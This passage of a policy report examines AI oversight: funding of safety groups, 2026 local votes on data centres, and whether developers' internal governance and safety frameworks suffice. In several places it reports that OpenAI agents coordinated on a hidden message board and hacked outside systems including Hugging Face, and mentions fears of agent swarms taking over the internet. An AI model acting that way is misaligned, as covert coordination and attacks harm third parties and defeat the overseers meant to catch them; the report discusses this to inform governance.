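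Funding is a more serious weakness. Much of the money for AI safety work comes from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute owes most of its wealth to a single cryptocurrency donation from Vitalik Buterin, and earlier received $10 million from Musk. If a few donors share a mistaken view of the risks, many apparently independent groups may repeat it.

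Developers are becoming funders too. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for health and for technical work on making society resilient to AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that nonprofit leaders are uneasy about the foundation's close ties to OpenAI's business. A group that hopes for a grant from the foundation has a reason to soften its criticism of OpenAI.

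Industry is also an interested party and has far more money for lobbying, but advocacy groups ask developers to disclose conflicts of interest and should disclose their own. A group could name its large donors, limit how much of its budget comes from any one of them, and refuse money from the companies it rates. Smaller groups may struggle to survive under the last two rules, which is a reason for public or pooled funding that no developer controls.

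Lack of access matters more for some questions than for others. The restructuring campaign relied on corporate filings, charity law and former employees, and did not need to test a model. Outsiders can also study released models, as the research lab Transluce did. But no campaign group can tell from public documents whether an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen. On such questions, a group can press for an independent evaluator to have access, then check whether the developer acted on the findings.

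## Local governments and communities

Data centres are the most visible part of AI development, and residents can decide whether they object to the noise or water use without access to the models that run there. In 2026, Americans in dozens of towns voted directly on data centres, but those votes gave them no say over what developers do with the computers inside.

### Powers over land, water and electricity

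American states let towns and counties decide how people may use land. A zoning code sets out what owners can build on each plot, so a company that wants to build a data centre on farmland usually needs the council to rezone the land before it can get building permits. A council can also declare a moratorium, which pauses applications while officials write new rules. Moratoriums often exempt projects already under way. Savannah's draft moratorium, for instance, would cover data centres of 10 megawatts or more but protect "vested rights", meaning permissions a builder already holds.

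Many cities also run the water system. Decisions about electricity usually rest with the utility and a state commission that approves its prices. In 2025 Ohio's commission required large new data centres served by one utility, AEP Ohio, to pay for up to 12 years for at least 85% of the electricity they request, even if they use less. Requests for connections then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many had been speculative. A data centre can avoid a long wait for a grid connection by generating its own power, but it then usually needs an air-pollution permit.

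Local governments can also attach conditions to the money they offer. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to make the city ask them before creating a tax-incentive district worth $10 million or more. Perry, Ohio, now requires developers of the largest data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks.

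A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a builder promises residents jobs, noise limits, money for schools or similar benefits in return for their support. Such promises became more common as opposition grew. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes OpenAI and other AI companies offering perks to residents and local governments. But residents don't always want to negotiate. In Ashville, Ohio, they rejected the terms that were to guide the village's talks with the data-centre company EdgeConneX.

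A town could ask for promises about AI safety too, but the company it bargains with is often not the AI developer. In Harwood, North Dakota, Applied Digital is building a data centre for Oracle, which rents computing to others. To bind a developer, a promise about model testing would have to be in both Applied Digital's contract with Oracle and Oracle's contract with the developer.

Residents may also hear about a project too late to bargain. Rogelberg reports that the mayors of Harwood and neighbouring Fargo signed non-disclosure agreements with Applied Digital in July 2025. According to one resident, residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September. Applied Digital says it holds far more public meetings than the law requires. Platt (2026) reports in *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* that opposition in Clarksville,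 Arkansas, began only after workers started clearing trees. In Little Rock, a draft measure, *An Ordinance to Establish a Temporary Eighteen-(18) Month Moratorium*, would address this by requiring impact studies and public disclosures about water, wastewater and noise.

States can take these local powers away. President Trump's December 2025 order called for a national framework that would mostly leave state rules on data centres in place.

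### The 2026 votes

By April 2026, Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, had identified five local ballot measures on data centres for that year. By November it had identified at least 50, in 13 states. Voters had decided 47 of them by 4 November and chose tighter control in 46.

Forty-one of those votes took place on 3 November. The table follows the breakdown by Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

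| Type of measure, 3 November | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, such as on large data centres only | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Passed |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Passed |
| Financial guarantees | 1 | Passed |
| Advisory vote against data centres | 2 | Passed |
| Advisory vote in favour | 7 | Defeated |
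| Rezoning or permission for a site | 5 | Defeated |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Defeated |
| Stricter review of large projects (Harwood) | 1 | Defeated |

Harwood was the only place where the industry's side won. Voters there rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. The measure would not have affected the data centre already under construction. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the mayor, who opposed the measure, rejected the idea that it was simply a referendum on data centres.

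The industry has won twice more since. Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*, reports that on 1 December Clarksville's voters approved two measures that together let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for the project there. The running total is now 46 out of 49. The vote was about financing, and construction had already begun. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, lists two more votes. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium on 8 December, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban on data centres of 25 megawatts or more on 15 December. These would bring the year's total to 51, one more than Ballotpedia had counted before Hollis joined the list.

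Other published totals differ mainly because of when people counted and what they included. Merino (2026), in *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash*, found the same 41 November measures but placed them in eight states, whereas Ballotpedia's results come from ten. Rogelberg uses a count of 45 from the firm Redbud Consulting. Its tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), also drew on county election offices and local reporting, and may have included measures that Ballotpedia left out. On election night, Whalen (2026), in *Voters across the country reject data centers*, used the same tracker to report 33 restrictions passed or leading, with roughly a dozen places still to report. In all these counts, Harwood was the only exception that day.

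A score of 46 out of 47 probably overstates how one-sided opinion is. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures. People tend to collect signatures where their neighbours are already angry. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners got about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, so there was no vote. Still, a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll that Whalen cites found that only 11% of Americans would support an AI data centre in their own community.

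Some campaigners turned to towns because they had lost elsewhere, a tactic known as venue shopping. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, links the rise in local measures to the Maine governor's veto of a statewide moratorium. The tactic worked in three Maine towns, which passed their own moratoria in November.

### Edmond and Memphis

NonDoc's *'I worry about these things'* traces the debate over data centres in Edmond, a suburb of Oklahoma City, to a council meeting in May 2026, when members approved a water rate and Councilman Barry Moore raised the subject. Nobody had applied to build one there, according to Hoodline (2026).

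In June, Edmond's city council passed *An Ordinance Declaring a Moratorium until December 31, 2026* (City of Edmond, 2026). It stopped the city from accepting applications for rezoning or permits to build, expand or run a data centre, and it included an appeal process. Residents spoke on both sides, and *Consideration of Data Center Moratorium Until End of 2026* (Govly, 2026) summarizes their concerns as water use, noise and strain on infrastructure. On 9 November the council voted 5–0 to extend the moratorium to 30 June 2027 (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026).

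Oklahoma City's own April moratorium has more exceptions. It exempted two facilities that were partway through approval, and in May the council exempted two more. According to KGOU's *After pausing data center development, OKC city council adds exemptions* (2026), it also let companies build or expand data centres that use less than 75 megawatts.

That limit is higher than it may sound. If each AI chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 75 megawatts can run 50,000 chips. If each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for chips sold in 2024, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take

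10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

A data centre small enough for Oklahoma City's exemption could therefore train a model large enough to fall under California's SB 53. The council was trying to protect the city's water and power, and had no reason to consider SB 53's threshold.

Memphis has more direct experience of frontier AI. In 2024, xAI built a data centre there in 122 days to train its models, and ran it partly on gas turbines while it waited for more power from the grid. According to Mahoney, much of the national opposition began with Black-led groups in Memphis, including Memphis Community Against Pollution, which objected to the air pollution and the lack of public oversight. The county health department, which issues air permits, approved 15 of the turbines in July 2025.

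The city's draft ordinance on data centres justifies a pause on the grounds that large ones can need unusual amounts of electricity, along with backup generators, substations, battery storage, cooling equipment and water. It also lists wastewater, stormwater, emergency services, traffic, lighting, vibration, noise and air quality. An 18-month moratorium failed in the council on a 6–6 tie. On 20 October members voted 7–5 for a 135-day moratorium, less than two weeks longer than xAI took to build its first data centre there. They discussed permanent rules on 9 November but did not vote on any.

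### How far this is oversight of AI

None of the reasons given in Edmond's debate or Memphis's draft concerns what AI models do. Local officials cannot see how a model behaves, and most of their objections would apply equally to a data centre that stores photographs. If a town had refused to host the computers OpenAI used for its July tests, the company could have run the same tests elsewhere with the monitoring still switched off.

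Some voters may have had wider worries. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A measure on a data centre may have been the only chance for people worried about jobs or about losing control of AI to vote on anything related to AI. But a council that refuses a permit on the grounds that AI is dangerous risks losing in court, because its zoning powers concern land use.

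American courts have sometimes let a government achieve one aim by citing another. In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants, even though only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. The court accepted California's explanation that it was worried about the cost of plants that had nowhere to send their waste. A town could likewise block an AI data centre over its water use or noise, even if its voters had other motives.

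When a local government refuses a data centre over a concern such as water use, the refusal lasts only until the builder addresses that concern. In August 2025, Tucson's council unanimously declined to annex the site of a large data centre called Project Blue after residents objected to its water use. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. The residents won an improvement, but it did not affect how anyone would train or test a model there.

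Local decisions can contribute more modestly to oversight by producing evidence that AI developers do not control. The research group Epoch AI already uses permits and satellite images to estimate the capacity of the largest AI data centres. A regulator could combine the same records with data on electricity use to check whether a company has probably trained a model above a legal threshold. Towns would need to publish who will use a data centre and how much power it will draw, which is hard if their mayors have signed non-disclosure agreements.

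Some opponents of AI development hope that local restrictions on data centers will slow it, because a developer cannot train a larger model without somewhere to put the chips. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* argues that successful restrictions could substantially affect AI capacity. This would be a crude form of control, because the developer would still decide how to use the chips it had and might cut safety research before cutting training.

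It would also let a few places decide for many. Harwood's 430 voters have a strong claim to decide how much noise they will tolerate near their elementary school, but no better claim than anyone else to decide how fast the world develops AI.

### Delay or relocation

Whether local refusals reduce total computing capacity depends on how easily projects can move. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, had counted $18 billion of blocked US projects and $46 billion of delayed ones by March 2025. The overall loss may be smaller than those figures, because a company can build a blocked project elsewhere.

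The moratoria of 2026 seem to have stopped few proposed projects. Edmond and Boise had no pending applications. Tulsa exempted the first two phases of Project Anthem, the only major project planned in Tulsa County, according to Morgan, in *Tulsa City Council votes to approve moratorium on data center construction*. Oklahoma City approved rezoning for a project whose application predated the city's pause, then extended the pause through 2027, as KTOK's *OKC Extends Data Center Moratorium Through 2027* (2026) reports. The pauses may still deter companies from applying, and they give cities time to write better rules. Tulsa's councillors expect to finish theirs by 31 March, according to Tomlinson (2026), in *Tulsa data center moratorium likely to be extended through 2027*.

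Several ballot measures targeted specific projects. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, refused to rezone land for a $6 billion data centre. Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, required a public vote on any project over $450 million at a former General Motors site. According to Ballotpedia News, a developer had proposed an $8 billion campus there that would use 800 megawatts. That power demand is more than ten times Oklahoma City's limit, and a company may struggle to find another site with so much power available.

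Data centre builders can often go to another city. In December 2026 the council of Piedmont, near Oklahoma City, voted 4–1 to rezone nearly 1,300 acres for data centres despite residents' objections. *Piedmont Council Rezones Nearly 1,300 Acres for Data Centers Over Residents' Objections* (The Oklahoma City Focal, 2026) reports that recalls or lawsuits may follow. The vote does not prove that the pauses in neighbouring cities sent any builders to Piedmont. The Memphis area shows more clearly how little a city boundary matters. xAI put turbines for its second Memphis data centre across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and in January 2026 announced a data centre there too.

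The effect of local refusals on total capacity depends on whether builders can find other sites. Suppose refusals affect a fifth of planned capacity, and each delays the builder by six months while it finds another site. New capacity would arrive an average of 1.2 months late (0.2 × 6), or about five weeks. If the builders never found other sites, a fifth of planned capacity would not be built. The votes of November 2026 are too recent to show which outcome is closer to reality, but the cases of Tucson and Southaven suggest that relocation and redesign are common. Refusals would have a much larger effect if whole states also refused, or if utilities ran out of power to offer.

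### AI localism and citizens' assemblies

Communities can also oversee how AI affects them once it is in use. Stefaan Verhulst of the GovLab, a research centre in New York, and Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, call this "AI localism". In *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence* (2025), they argue that local people understand the setting best, can see and influence decisions directly, and are more likely to accept rules they helped write. They recommend citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen residents spend enough time with experts to weigh the options and agree on proposals. The GovLab's database contains 153 examples of AI localism.

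City rules on AI can be binding, but cities may struggle to enforce them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of software that helps them choose whom to hire. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found audits from only 18. The law leaves employers to decide whether their software is covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

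Public participation can change an AI system without changing what a city does. For *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) worked with 30 community organisations in Montréal over two years to find out what residents want from public spaces. Participants made 37,710 pairwise comparisons of 13,462 AI-generated images of such spaces, judging them on six criteria, including inclusivity and accessibility. Mushkani used the comparisons to adjust an image generator, then asked residents at a workshop to compare its pictures with the original model's. They preferred the adjusted model's pictures in 700 judgments and the original's in 300, but had no preference in 1,100, more than half the total. The city did not have to build anything differently as a result.

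Amsterdam developed an algorithm to select welfare applications for investigation and consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, who objected to the whole idea. The city went ahead with a trial in 2023, then abandoned the algorithm because it showed new biases and did no better than caseworkers. The trial results seem to have influenced that decision more than the council's objections, although the council had been right to object.

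Amsterdam could stop the algorithm because it was the city's own. Charlotte, North Carolina, can similarly act on data centres. According to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it paired a 150-day moratorium with a task force that would meet seven times and recommend rules, which the council has the power to adopt. No city has comparable authority over how a developer trains or tests a frontier model. Verhulst and Chwalisz object to a global citizens' assembly on AI because no public authority at that level could enforce its conclusions, and a local assembly on frontier development would have the same weakness. Its members could still deliberate on how much risk they would accept, but they would have to send their conclusions to a legislature or regulator able to act on them.

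## The case for keeping oversight inside the developers

A town can find out how much power a data centre draws, but only the developer's staff can read the logs of the models running there and stop one within minutes. Supporters of developer-centred oversight therefore want most effort to go into developers' internal governance, such as who tests a model, who hears about a problem and who can say no.

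In the strong version of this view, outsiders should have no role in oversight. In the weak version, developers should build good internal governance first, and outside institutions should add to it.

Few people defend the strong version of this case outright, but the Trump administration comes close. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated the accord as if the work were done, whereas Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

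The weak version of the case is older. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) said that the companies making voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), by Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the 2026 accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered.

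The best positive argument for starting inside the companies is what Amodei (2026) calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. It can spread this way within months, without a law.

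Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit. His larger objection is that Anthropic also races to build more capable models, which pushes everyone else to go faster, and that its "top" is still far too low. The mechanism works only for practices that candidates can see. A candidate may know that a company publishes its test results, but not whether anyone turned on monitoring for a particular test.

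Amodei himself wants legislation as well. He supplies several of the best premises for the developer-centred view without accepting its strong conclusion.

### Knowledge and access

President Trump made the argument from knowledge after the White House meeting. He told reporters that it is very hard for somebody to come and "get into these models" because they are so complex, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

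The point about access is easier to answer, because developers can give outsiders access voluntarily or be required to by law. METR's investigators read OpenAI's transcripts by invitation, and the European Commission can now demand a model's weights. Developers also know less about their own systems than the argument assumes. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI did, and the people leading OpenAI's earlier security response did not know that the agents had a message board.

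Expertise is harder to move outside the developers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) discusses Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside the companies. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that evaluators who earn the same will depend on funders with a stake in the company. Banking supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to accept them and can fine the banks heavily.

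Karpf means this as a case for government power, but a more powerful regulator would still have to compete for the same people against developers who pay more. The developers' advantage in knowledge will therefore probably last for some time. This is a good reason to have their staff do most of the testing, but not to let the companies decide who else may examine their systems.

### Speed

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. He points out that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now write most of the leading companies' software. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because the standards were late, which is a fair example of institutions moving more slowly than the technology.

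But a company that can act quickly may still choose not to. OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board in late May, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 10 July. Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If that duty had covered what OpenAI's staff saw in May, the report would have been due about four weeks before the attack. The duty probably did not cover it, which is a fault in the law's definitions rather than its deadline.

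The argument does hold for emergencies. No agency could have reviewed OpenAI's logs and ordered a shutdown within minutes, but outsiders can still require someone inside the company to review the logs and order the shutdown. Fire regulations similarly require alarms so that people can leave a building without waiting for an official.

### Danger before release

The third argument is that much of the risk arises before outsiders could normally see the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries most about AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, work that happens inside the companies. He also fears that within 6–12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

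He is right that much of the danger comes from unreleased models. Nearly all the agents in the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the EU's research exemption may keep such models outside the AI Act until a company puts them to use.

If a model can do damage during training, an outside check at release comes too late. However, this means the check should come earlier, and it does not follow that only the company should carry out oversight. Amodei draws the same conclusion and wants evaluators to examine the training process as well as finished models. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he also proposes that companies complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and that the government be able to block either step if the risk to the public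 is unacceptable.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, agrees, though he expects contested judgments because the science of risk assessment is immature. He still prefers a government's flawed judgment to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

The remaining argument is that a developer runs far more experiments than any agency could review, so its own staff will have to watch most of them.

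### Secrets and hazards

Outside scrutiny can also expose information that should stay private. xAI argues in its lawsuit against California's training-data law that its datasets are trade secrets. Anthropic's terms for its embedded evaluators let the company remove proprietary or security-sensitive material from what the evaluators publish.

The security concern is the more serious. Losing a trade secret costs a company money, but nobody can recall stolen model weights or a published recipe for a pathogen. Developers' own security is also imperfect. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic's security and alignment did not yet meet the standard it wanted for its next generation of models. Each additional person with access to the weights gives a thief another possible way to get them.

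These are good reasons not to publish everything or give copies of a model to a dozen institutions, but weaker reasons to refuse a confidential inspection on the developer's own machines, during which the weights never leave the building. Governments also leak information, so the number of inspectors should be small.

Besides security, companies have a legal motive for leaving out details, because a precise public promise is easier to sue over than a vague one. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which motive explains a missing detail.

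### Careful companies and careless rivals

If outside rules burden only the developers that obey them, less careful developers gain. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei makes the international version of this argument in his November essay, rejecting a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

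Within one country, this is mainly an argument against relying on voluntary restraint, since a law can slow every company at once. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Anthropic has also said that a pause would need the participation of the leading companies and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Competitors are unlikely to trust one another's claims to have slowed, so somebody else would have to check them.

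Foreign rivals are a better reason for caution. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. A rule that delayed every American release by six weeks would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and a one-year delay would use up all of it. Reporting duties would use up far less of it than either delay.

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and rarely mentions international coordination. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would require slowing development for many years, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, neither a national regulator nor a company can solve the problem alone. The argument about rivals is therefore still a reason to oppose expensive rules that only one country adopts, but a weak one to oppose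 inspections and incident reports.

### How developers govern themselves

A well-designed safety framework pairs a warning sign with a required response. For example, the warning sign might be that a model can guide a novice through most of the steps in making a known pathogen. The required response might be filters that block 99.9% of such requests in testing, along with stronger security for the model's weights. If the developer cannot put both safeguards in place, the framework should commit it to stop training or releasing the model until it can.

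Someone must then be responsible for applying the framework. A risk officer with executive rank can tell the chief executive that a model is not ready. Internal auditors check whether other teams did what the framework requires. They are more useful if they report to the board, because otherwise the executives whose work they check would control their careers. A board committee can hear from the risk officer and the auditors, and can overrule management.

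OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, which is one of the strongest internal powers at any developer. But two attorneys general secured that power, so it is an odd example for the strong version of the developer-centred view.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, as is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance profit against a public purpose, which gives them legal cover to delay a profitable model for safety reasons but seldom forces them to. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so someone whose computer was attacked by an AI agent could not. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

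The hardest power to establish is the authority to pause. Executives can always stop a training run if they want to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said the July breach had forced the company to pause its own training run. Internal governance adds something only when it can stop a run that executives would rather continue.

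### What twelve safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed study of these documents. It scores the twelve companies that had published a framework after promising one at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. The 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company defines the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

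Each company received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed everything. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores. The table's last column combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion, to show what a company could score by copying its competitors' best promises.

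| Area | Median | Highest company | Best promises combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The large gap in governance is a problem for the developer-centred view that companies should build internal governance first. Most had made little progress on even the easiest parts. Appointing a risk officer requires no scientific breakthrough, yet the median score for having one was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on internal audit.

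Most companies also left open whether they would pause, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Several measured a model's risk relative to what competitors had already released. If every company does this, one careless release can lower the standard for the whole industry.

All twelve companies also scored 10% or less on processes for discovering kinds of risk outside their existing lists, and below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of precautions they would take.

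Stelling and colleagues scored only what the companies' frameworks promise, so Anthropic's 34% does not measure how safe the company is. A careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. They also deliberately used a demanding benchmark, which industries with decades of experience helped to set. Other raters who look at a wider range of evidence rank the companies differently. For instance, Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

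SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The team disclosed this, and readers can check the reasons for G42's scores. The tie is still a small example of how hard it is to find experts in this field who have no ties to the companies they assess.

### Whether developers keep their promises

A promise in a framework does little good if the company breaks or rewrites it. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* notes that there is limited evidence on how well developers' mostly voluntary risk management works in practice. More detailed figures come from studies of particular sets of promises.

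In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the public conduct of 16 companies against the commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, although a company might have good security and prefer not to describe it.

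Compliance with the Seoul commitments of 2024 was simpler to check, since each company had promised to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues found that twelve had done so and six, including the French developer Mistral, had not. Publishing a framework did not guarantee compliance either. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report on its test results, though it had committed to share them. Its draft framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking. The final version, published the next month, left out the thresholds.

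Companies can also avoid breaking their commitments by weakening them. Stelling and colleagues found several revisions that made commitments less specific without a clear explanation. Some changes may be reasonable, because a threshold that made sense in 2023 may not make sense three years later. But outsiders can't tell whether a change is justified unless the company publishes what it changed and why.

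Anthropic's policy shows how competition can weaken the commitments of even a company that takes safety seriously. Earlier versions barred it from training models above a certain level of capability unless adequate safeguards were in place. The February 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise, on the grounds that stopping alone while others continued could leave the world less safe. This reasoning is respectable, and it applies the argument about careless rivals to the company's own rules. It also means that a developer may drop an internal promise to pause at about the time keeping it would start to require a sacrifice.

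### Anthropic's delay

Nine months later Anthropic did slow down. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic did this mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Amodei would extend the delay if needed.

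As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making future models more capable.

Amodei called a six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is substantial for Anthropic, since it would erase about half of a three-month lead. But the effect on AI progress as a whole looks small. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of what drives progress does not stop.

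The two-week wait could have a larger effect because it repeats with every new model. The table gives estimates for a wait that lasts throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
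| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence |

The last two figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Gould and Bostock used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation. Such forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI will speed up research, but the estimates would have to be far off for these measures to provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

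An outsider could verify little of this without Anthropic's help. Satellite images and power records would not show whether pretraining had begun, because the same chips can run other work. The public also cannot tell whether the run would really have started in November. An evaluator inside the company could check both using its plans and computing records, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could also look for anyone using a new model in capabilities research before the 14 days ended, though Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

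It is harder to check whether the delay achieved its purpose than how long it lasted. An evaluator could confirm that Anthropic had fixed a particular security weakness, but to judge whether it had met its "higher standard", they would need to know what the standard was before the work began. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar point about earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

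The delay is good evidence that a developer will sometimes make a real sacrifice for safety before anything has gone wrong. It is weaker evidence that other developers will, and no rule requires Anthropic to do so again.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The accord of 29 September 2026 was an attempt to get several developers to make the same promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The White House called it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump, who prefers to call AI "super intelligence", published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

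According to Duball, the one-page document has four points. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. They should give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. Outside parties should assess the company, and an independent committee of the board should review reports on how the controls are working.

These are sensible choices, and on paper they address several of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found. If all six companies had working internal audits and independent board committees, the industry would have much better oversight than it did in December 2025. In the Joint Commitment, the companies also agreed that outsiders should check their work, which weakens the strong version of the developer-centred view.

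The government announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. Asked about misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could step in. Duball notes that he omitted the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices and would be the obvious agency to act if a company misrepresented its controls.

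The public could check whether a company had a board committee, who sat on it and whether its members had other ties to the business. A company could also name its outside assessor. But the public could not tell whether the assessor had seen the riskiest tests, whether the committee had ever refused anything, or whether the oversight staff could really stop a run over an executive's objection. OpenAI already had a board safety committee when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

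A signatory could therefore satisfy the visible parts of the Joint Commitment within weeks and leave the difficult parts undone. The commitment might still gain some legal force if a company publicly claims to follow it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's public statements about its precautions, but a promise as general as "robust internal controls" would be hard to enforce that way.

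## How standards and safety frameworks could take account of outside venues

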